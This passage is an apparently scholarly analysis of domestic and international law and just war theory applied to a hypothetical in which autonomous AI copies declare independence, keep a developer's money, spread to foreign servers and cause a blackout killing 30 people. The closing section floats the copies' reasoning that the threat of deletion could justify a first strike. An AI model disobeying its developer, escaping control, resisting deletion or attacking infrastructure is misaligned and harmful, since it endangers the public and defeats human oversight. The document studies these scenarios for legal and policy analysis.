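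Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. In *Congress Has the Authority to Stop Extrajudicial Killings at Sea*, Bert (2026), a retired Coast Guard rear admiral, argues that Congress could end the campaign at sea through the annual defence authorization act. Bert recommends cutting off its funding and stating in law that designating a group as terrorist does not authorize force against it.

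A President could send Congress the same kind of notice about the copies. The notice would not by itself create an armed conflict, but the boat strikes had gone on for well over a year without Congress or a court stopping them, so a President might expect it to be enough in practice.

### The Alien Enemies Act and a gang

Courts have intervened more when the government relied on a particular wartime statute. On 14 March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 against Venezuelan members of the gang Tren de Aragua. The Act allows the President to detain and remove a hostile country's citizens aged 14 or older, but only if there is a declared war with a "foreign nation or government", or an invasion or "predatory incursion" by one. Presidents had previously used it only in the War of 1812 and the two world wars. Trump claimed that the gang was invading the United States, partly at the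 direction of Venezuela's government.

The government flew detainees out of the country the next day, despite a judge's orders. In April the Supreme Court required the government to give detainees notice and time to go to court, and then barred removals from northern Texas under the Act while a case there continued.

Judge Southwick, writing for a divided Fifth Circuit panel in *W.M.M. v. Trump* (2025), ruled against the government. He accepted the President's findings of fact, including that Venezuela's government was directing the gang, but held that courts decide whether those facts amount to an invasion or predatory incursion. The panel concluded there was neither, because the President had not found that the migrants were an "armed, organized force" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump Suffers New Setback on Use of Wartime Deportation Law*).

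The full court cancelled the panel's ruling by agreeing to rehear the case, and on 13 August 2026 it dismissed the appeal without deciding whether Trump had used the Act lawfully. Chief Judge Elrod (2026), in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, explained that the government had removed all three named detainees under ordinary immigration law, so a ruling could no longer help them. Judge James Ho would have upheld the proclamation, reasoning that courts must defer to a President who declares an invasion.

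The law professor Stephen Vladeck's *244. The End of the Alien Enemies Act Litigation?* argues that the government deliberately made the cases moot to avoid defending the proclamation. It adds that nobody appears to have been removed under the Act since the first flights. Other suits are pending. El Diario NY's *¿Qué significa que Corte deseche demanda contra Ley de Enemigos Extranjeros* (2026) reports that the American Civil Liberties Union's lawyer said in August that the Supreme Court's ban for northern Texas was still in force. But the ban was to last only until the Fifth Circuit ruled and any timely request for Supreme Court review was resolved.

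The Act could not apply to the copies in version 2, because no foreign nation or government was behind the attack. In version 3, the President might claim that B was directing the copies and use the Act against B's citizens in the United States. A court following Southwick's approach would accept that claim as fact and then ask whether causing a blackout with code was an invasion or predatory incursion. Kyrylenko (2025) reports that Southwick thought modern developments such as cyberattacks might affect how the Act applies. The copies could not be alien enemies, because they are not citizens of any country and are younger than 14, the Act's minimum age.

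### Britain, Germany and France

In Britain, ministers decide on war under the royal prerogative. After the House of Commons voted on invading Iraq in 2003, a convention developed that it should have a chance to debate military action beforehand. The government's Cabinet Manual of 2011 accepts this convention, except in an emergency. In 2013 David Cameron dropped plans to bomb Syria after losing a Commons vote by 285 to 272, but Theresa May joined strikes on Syria in 2018 without asking the Commons first.

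No British statute restricts the war prerogative to conflicts with states, so ministers could probably order force against the copies without deciding what they were. Whether the conflict counted as a war could still affect the company hosting them. In *Burmah Oil v. Lord Advocate* (1965), the House of Lords held that the Crown owed compensation for oil installations that British forces had destroyed to keep them from the Japanese. Parliament reversed the result with the War Damage Act 1965, which removes the common-law right to compensation for lawful destruction during a war in which the sovereign is engaged. If British forces lawfully destroyed a data centre, its owner would therefore want a court to find that there had been no war.

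Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, has stricter conditions. Under Article 115a, the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, declares a "state of defence" if the country's territory is under attack by armed force or about to be. The government must request the declaration and the upper house must consent. The Bundestag must approve it by two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all its members. If parliament cannot meet in time, a smaller joint committee may decide. If the committee cannot act either and the attack has begun, the law treats the declaration as made when the attack started. In a state of defence, command of the armed forces passes from the defence minister to the chancellor.

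Article 115a does not specify who the attacker must be, but lawyers generally take it to mean an attack from outside Germany. It might therefore cover version 3, if the Bundestag accepted that using code to cut the power counts as armed force. Version 2 would fall under the rules for internal emergencies. Article 87a allows soldiers to fight "organized and armed insurgents" if the police cannot cope and the danger threatens the existence of the state or its democratic order. One regional blackout would probably not meet that test, and a court might also hold that insurgents must be people.

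Article 35 of the French constitution requires parliament to authorize a declaration of war. France has not declared one since 1939. For other military action abroad, the government must inform parliament within three days and obtain its approval to continue beyond four months. These rules would give a French government more freedom than a German one in version 3, at least at first. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, President François Hollande told parliament that France was at war, but he used a 1955 law on states of emergency and did not ask for a declaration. A French president could similarly speak of war with the copies without using Article 35.

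### Whether declaring war concedes independence

Suppose A's legislature declares war on the copies because it rejects their claim of independence. The declaration may seem to concede the claim:

1. War exists only between independent states.
2. By declaring war on the copies, A asserts that it is at war with them.
3. A therefore asserts that the copies are an independent state.
4. But A's position is that the copies are not independent.

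The shipowners in the Prize Cases made a related argument. They said the Confederates still owed allegiance to the United States and so were traitors, not enemies. In their view, the government could punish the Confederates under criminal law but not use war powers against them.

Grier rejected the first premise. A party can be a belligerent even if the government denies its independence, and the government can treat the same people as enemies in battle and as criminals in court. He found it absurd that rebels should have the rights of war while the government they were fighting did not. The ICRC's *United States, The Prize Cases* reprints a similar argument, apparently from the government's lawyers, that under the owners' theory only the side that did not claim to be the state could use the powers of war.

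The United States blockaded the Confederacy and exchanged prisoners with it for years without conceding its independence. It showed this after winning the war, when it voided the Confederacy's debts through the Fourteenth Amendment.

The Prize Cases are less helpful to a government that formally declares war on artificial agents, because Lincoln had fought without a declaration and Grier thought Congress could not declare war on a state of the Union. If the United States declared war on the copies, they could argue that the declaration recognized them as a state. All 11 earlier declarations named nations, and the President, who would have to sign this one, is the only official who can recognize a foreign state. A court would probably still reject the argument, especially if the declaration said that it did not recognize the copies as a state.

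Even with a disclaimer, declaring war on the copies would imply that they can be a party to a war, which fits badly with A's position that they are somebody's property. The same problem did not arise in the Prize Cases, where nobody doubted that the Confederates were people who could be enemies.

Congress would avoid most of this difficulty if it limited the authorization to specified computers and software, set an end date, and stated that the authorization does not recognize the copies as a state or a belligerent. When Congress has wanted to proclaim another country's independence, it has done so expressly. On 20 April 1898 President McKinley signed a joint resolution declaring Cuba independent of Spain, and five days later Congress declared war on Spain.

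## What would justify using force

A's legislature can make force lawful under domestic law, but its vote doesn't change A's obligations to B under international law. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids A from using force in B's territory unless B consents, the Security Council authorizes it, or A is defending itself against an armed attack under Article 51. In version 2 of the test case, A can respond on its own territory under its own law, so the Charter matters most in version 3.

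The Security Council could act without deciding what the copies are, because it only has to find a threat to the peace. In 2014 it found one in the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, which had no attacker. Article 41 of the Charter lets the Council order all UN members to interrupt "telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication", which would plausibly cover disconnecting a data centre. If that failed, the Council could authorize force. A resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from a permanent member, so it would probably fail if B was a permanent member or a close ally of one.

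### Which harms amount to an armed attack

Version 1 gives A no right of self-defence. Publishing a claim of independence is not an armed attack, and neither is disobeying a developer or keeping its $50 million, although keeping the money might be theft if a person did it. Patients might die if the copies stopped running the hospital network, but withdrawing a service is not normally a use of force.

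Many states judge a cyber operation by comparing its "scale and effects" with those of conventional weapons. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper from the Australian Army Research Centre, collects their examples of armed attacks. New Zealand's example is an operation that disables a nuclear reactor's cooling and causes serious damage and loss of life. Britain's examples include disabling air traffic control so that an airliner crashes. Most states require more violence for an armed attack than for a use of force, but the United States uses the same threshold for both. The theft of data from Hugging Face in July 2026 would not meet this standard.

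The blackout in version 3 would probably justify using force, since it killed 30 people. In the *Oil Platforms* case (2003), the International Court of Justice did not rule out that mining a single warship could be enough to trigger the right of self-defense. An armed attack can give a state that right even if the violence is too brief to create a non-international armed conflict.

It is less certain that a blackout with no human behind it can be an attack. The Australian paper treats autonomous software as a tool that people use, and harm from a tool without a user may be closer to an accident. In January 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada asked for compensation, the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, and neither government treated the crash as an armed attack. The copies, unlike the satellite, chose a target and planned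 an operation against it. No state seems to have published a view on such a case.

If the blackout was not an attack, A could plead necessity, which excuses an otherwise unlawful act when it is the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger. Lawyers often cite the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British territorial waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the leaking oil, and no government protested. However, most lawyers think necessity cannot excuse a breach of Article 2(4), so it might cover deleting the copies remotely but not bombing a building in B.

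### Attackers that are not states

Article 51 does not specify who must carry out the armed attack. In its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's barrier in the occupied West Bank, the International Court of Justice described the article as recognizing self-defence against an "armed attack by one State against another State". The court noted that Israel did not attribute the attacks it faced to a foreign state. Judge Rosalyn Higgins replied that the text of Article 51 does not limit self-defence to attacks by states.

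The wall opinion is weaker authority than that phrase suggests. The Court also rejected Israel's argument for a second reason, that the attacks came from territory Israel controlled. Advisory opinions also don't bind states.

In *Democratic Republic of the Congo v. Uganda* (2005), the Court declined to decide whether a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by irregular forces. Uganda said it had sent troops into Congo partly to stop rebels who were attacking it from there. The Court found no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved in the attacks, and held that Uganda had no right of self-defence against Congo. Judges Pieter Kooijmans and Bruno Simma wrote separately that a state may defend itself against large-scale attacks by such forces.

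Supporters of a wider right rely on Security Council Resolutions 1368 and 1373, which the Council adopted within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Both affirm the right of self-defence, and neither attributes the attacks to a state. Critics point out that the resolutions mention the right only in their preambles and do not authorize force against anyone.

States still disagree about whether self-defence requires an attack attributable to a state. In a 2019 statement that the Australian paper quotes, France linked self-defence against a major cyberattack to proof of such attribution. On that view, A could not use force in version 3 unless the blackout was legally B's act.

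### The unwilling-or-unable doctrine

Even if the copies can commit an armed attack, A must justify using force in the territory of a state that has attacked nobody. The usual argument is that a victim may act if the host state is "unwilling or unable" to stop the attackers. Terranova (2023), in *Protecting State Sovereignty in the Age of Emerging Technologies*, follows the legal scholar Ashley Deeks in tracing this doctrine to the law of neutrality, which allows a country at war to attack enemy forces in a neutral country that fails to stop them from operating there.

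An early use of the doctrine against a non-state group came in 1837, when British forces crossed from Canada into the United States and burned the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying Canadian rebels. The British envoy, Lord Ashburton, later argued that American authorities had watched the rebels attack Canada and done nothing.

Terranova cites a 2016 count in which ten states, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Turkey, had expressly endorsed the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, and three more had relied on similar reasoning. Syria, Venezuela, Ecuador and Cuba objected when an American-led coalition bombed Islamic State in Syria. Russia counts as an endorser because it invoked the doctrine in 2002 over Chechen fighters in Georgia, but it opposed the same argument over Syria in 2014. The doctrine is therefore not settled law. Critics object above all that the victim decides for itself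 whether the host is unwilling or unable, without anyone having to verify the decision.

Belgium argued more narrowly that Islamic State had occupied an area of Syria that the Syrian government did not effectively control. A could use this argument if the copies had driven B's police away from the data centre. But in version 3, B still controls the building and refuses to act.

Terranova expects armed groups to acquire AI weapons faster than many states, particularly the least developed, can build defences. Such a state might do everything it could against attackers on its territory and still count as "unable", so a victim state could bomb it even though it had done nothing wrong. Terranova would therefore drop "unable" from the doctrine. The victim would first have to offer help, and could use force only if the host refused a level of help reasonably likely to stop the threat. Terranova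 also wants victims to show that they are better able than the host to stop it.

Terranova is writing about people who use AI as a weapon, so applying the proposal to agents that act for nobody is an inference. The proposal also leaves a loophole, because the victim still judges whether the help the host accepted was enough. A powerful state could demand more than the host would allow and then call the host unwilling.

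B's refusal in version 3 would satisfy the existing doctrine, and it would satisfy Terranova's version of the doctrine if B had also turned down help. A would need to send B its evidence, ask B to disconnect the copies, and allow a reasonable time for an answer. B might have a good reason to hesitate, such as its own hospitals' use of the scheduling network. If B agreed to suspend the copies but would not hand over their weights, A could no longer call B unwilling, because the attacks would stop.

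### What the host state owes, and when the attack is its own

*Corfu Channel* (1949) is the leading case on a state's duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to harm another state. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice held that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them.

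B would breach this duty if it knew about the attacks and failed to take reasonable steps against them. Some governments doubt that the duty is binding in cyberspace. If it is, A could respond to a breach by demanding compensation and taking countermeasures. A countermeasure breaks an obligation A owes to B in order to press B to comply, and it must not involve force.

A warning from A would make it hard for B to claim ignorance. The United States and China may have a channel for such warnings. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) covers the agreement that Washington announced on 25 September, after President Trump met President Xi Jinping. As Washington announced it, the agreement included a channel for AI incidents. China's statement called the talks an "AI Dialogue". The announcement did not change the law on self-defence. But if A and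 B had such a channel, B could also use it to show that it was investigating, which would weaken A's claim that B was unwilling.

B's failure to stop the copies would not make their attack an act of B. In a chapter of *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law*, edited by Liivoja and Väljataga (2021), Samuli Haataja applies the general rules on attribution to autonomous software. A state is responsible for its own organs and for private bodies it has empowered to exercise governmental authority. It is also responsible for groups that act on its instructions or under its effective control, and for conduct it later adopts as its own. Haataja concludes that a state could not escape responsibility by making its software a legal person, because attribution depends on the factual link between the state and the software.

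Haataja also argues that software cannot act outside its instructions, since people set its overall goal in advance. That describes Stuxnet well, a reportedly American and Israeli worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, as its makers had programmed it to do. But the argument is a poor fit for a trained model that no longer pursues the goals its developer intended.

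This weakness would not help a government whose own army had deployed the copies, because a state is responsible for the acts of its organs even when they disobey orders. In the *Caire* case (1929), Mexico was held responsible for soldiers who killed a Frenchman after trying to extort money from him.

In version 3, B neither built nor directs the copies, and refusing to act is not the same as adopting the attack. B would come much closer to adopting it if its cyber forces shielded the copies from A's countermeasures so that the attacks could continue (Haataja takes a similar example from the *Tallinn Manual*). A could then argue that a state had attacked it, and would not need the unwilling-or-unable doctrine.

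### Disconnection, seizure, sabotage or a strike

Force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. A has four main options in version 3, and only some of them involve force.

| Option | What A would do | What would make it lawful | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection | Block traffic from the data centres on A's own networks | A's domestic law | The copies can route traffic through other countries |
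| Seizure | Take the servers or the money | B's consent, or a court order where the assets are | A's police may not raid a building in B |
| Sabotage | Delete the copies remotely or disable their servers | Countermeasures or necessity if the damage is slight; otherwise self-defence | Other customers may use the same machines |
| Strike | Send missiles or soldiers | Self-defence or Security Council authorization | People may die, and the copies may have backups |

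A strike is unnecessary if a milder measure would prevent the next attack. If engineers could disconnect A's power grid from the internet overnight, A would have to do that first. Self-defence also requires an attack that is still under way or about to resume. If the copies had stopped attacking a month ago and were planning no further attacks, bombing them would be punishment, which the Charter does not allow.

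Proportionality limits A to the force it needs to end the attack. If the attack killed 30 people in A, that would not entitle A to kill 30 people in B. In the Congo case, the Court remarked that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from Uganda's border did not seem proportionate to the raids Uganda complained of. Similarly, A could not destroy every data centre in B to stop copies running in two of them.

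A strike might not work, because the surviving copies could rent servers in a third country. A would therefore need good evidence that destroying these machines would prevent another blackout. A could probably meet Terranova's requirement of greater ability if the copies needed specialized hardware in B that they could not replace.

Sabotage would endanger fewer people, but the law on it is unsettled. According to the Australian paper, France and Iran seem to regard any unauthorized entry into their computer systems as a breach of sovereignty, while New Zealand does not. Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. A could also be responsible for an unlawful use of force if its deletion program spread to a hospital in B and destroyed equipment there, even if A had not intended the harm.

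The paper is particularly cautious about systems that hack back automatically. Such a system would have to identify the attacker, judge how serious the attack was and choose a proportionate response, possibly before anyone could intervene.

On these facts, disconnection would be easiest for A to justify, followed by limited sabotage and then a strike. If A used force in self-defence, Article 51 would require it to report this to the Security Council immediately.

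### Just war theory with and without moral status

A lawful war can still be morally wrong. Just war theory, which goes back to Augustine and Thomas Aquinas, sets conditions for going to war, including just cause, legitimate authority, last resort and proportionality. What these conditions require of A depends partly on whether the copies have moral status, meaning that harming them can wrong the copies themselves and not only their owner.

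**Just cause.** Stopping an attack that kills people is a just cause whether or not the copies have moral status. If they lack it, A needs a just cause only for endangering people or entering B, and in version 1 the developer may delete the copies just because they no longer do their job. If they have moral status, they may be justly resisting ownership in version 1. Using force to return them to their developer would then resemble Napoleon's 1802 expedition to Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, against people who had freed themselves from slavery. But a just grievance would not excuse killing 30 people.

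Moral status would also restrict whom A may attack in version 3. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues that people lose their protection from attack only if they are responsible for an unjust threat. Copies that played no part in the blackout would therefore be bystanders. Ordinary morality does not allow killing people for what they would have done, even if A argues that these copies have the same weights as the attackers and would have done the same in their place.

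**Legitimate authority.** Aquinas required the authority of a sovereign in order to rule out private wars. This would forbid a developer from attacking servers in B on its own initiative, whether or not the copies have moral status. If they do, A's government is also deciding the fate of beings it does not represent and is in dispute with, which is a reason to involve an independent court or an international body. The copies' leaders might have no better authority, since a few copies could have ordered the blackout without asking the rest.

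**Last resort.** Michael Walzer, the author of *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), points out that there is always something else to try, so nobody can take the last-resort condition literally. Before using force, A must try reasonable alternatives that could work before more people die. If the copies are only things, A owes those efforts to the people in danger and should talk to the copies only if talking might save lives. If the copies have moral status, A also owes them an offer of terms and should suspend them rather than delete them where it can.

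**Proportionality.** Suppose a strike would destroy all 20,000 copies and kill ten technicians, but prevent a blackout that would kill 30 people. If the copies have no moral status, A has to weigh ten deaths against 30. If A thinks each copy has a 1% chance of mattering as much as a human being, destroying them would count as an expected loss of 200 lives, and the strike would look indefensible.

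The figure of 200 is easy to challenge. The copies responsible for the attack may have lost their protection. The others might lose only a few hours of memory if somebody has saved the weights and each copy's current state. Multiplying would also reward the copies for making more copies, since 200,000 of them would count as 2,000 lives. But if A ignored the copies' possible moral status, it would be treating an unsettled question as if the answer were certainly no.

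### Force against a danger that is still growing

Lawyers distinguish force against an imminent attack from preventive force, which is used to stop a danger that might arise later. The traditional test comes from the diplomatic letters about the *Caroline*, in which the American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, accepted self-defence only where the need was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

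*Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (Leys, 2020) describes the disagreement over whether even the right to use force against an imminent attack survived the UN Charter. Yoram Dinstein held that Article 51 excludes preventive force. Thomas Franck thought it absurd to make a state wait for a first strike that might be decisive. The Australian paper reports that George Brandis, then Australia's attorney-general, proposed a standard suited to fast cyberattacks. Under his standard, a state may act if the attacker is clearly committed to attacking and the state would otherwise lose its last opportunity to defend itself. In 2002 the United States argued for a broader right to act against less immediate threats, but most other states rejected it.

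Under Brandis's standard, A might lawfully use force if the copies in B had entered the control systems of A's grid and announced a blackout for midnight, and B was ignoring A's calls. A could not lawfully use force merely because the copies were doubling in number every month.

The moral argument for acting earlier is that artificial agents can spread quickly, and a government that waits may lose its only chance to stop them. If early force would kill *C* people, and a later attack would kill *H* people with probability *p*, the simplest form of the argument justifies force whenever *pH* is greater than *C*. For example, if early force would kill ten people and the later attack would kill 100,000, a probability above 0.01% is enough.

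Nobody can reliably estimate such a small probability, and a frightened government can always imagine a larger *H*. The same reasoning would let B bomb A's AI laboratories, because their models might escape too. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq largely over weapons Iraq no longer had. Early force can also make a danger worse. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein put more effort into a secret nuclear weapons programme. If the agents expect a preventive strike, they may also have a reason to attack first.

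Governments can misread an immediate threat too. Leys describes how, during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine armed with nuclear torpedoes. Its crew believed the Americans were trying to kill them, but the second-in-command, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to agree to a launch because he did not think the submarine was under attack.

Walzer allows force somewhat earlier than Webster did. He requires a clear intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk. On this basis he defends Israel's first strike against Egypt in 1967. Copies that threatened A while mapping its power grid might meet his conditions. Growth alone would not, because it shows neither hostile intent nor preparation for an attack.

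Most of these objections concern force that kills people or crosses a border. If the copies have no moral status, A does them no wrong by switching them off early on its own territory, provided its domestic law allows the seizure and the hospitals have a replacement. If they do have moral status, deleting harmless copies because they might become dangerous is much harder to defend. The copies could also use the same reasoning to argue that A's growing ability to delete them gives them grounds to strike first.
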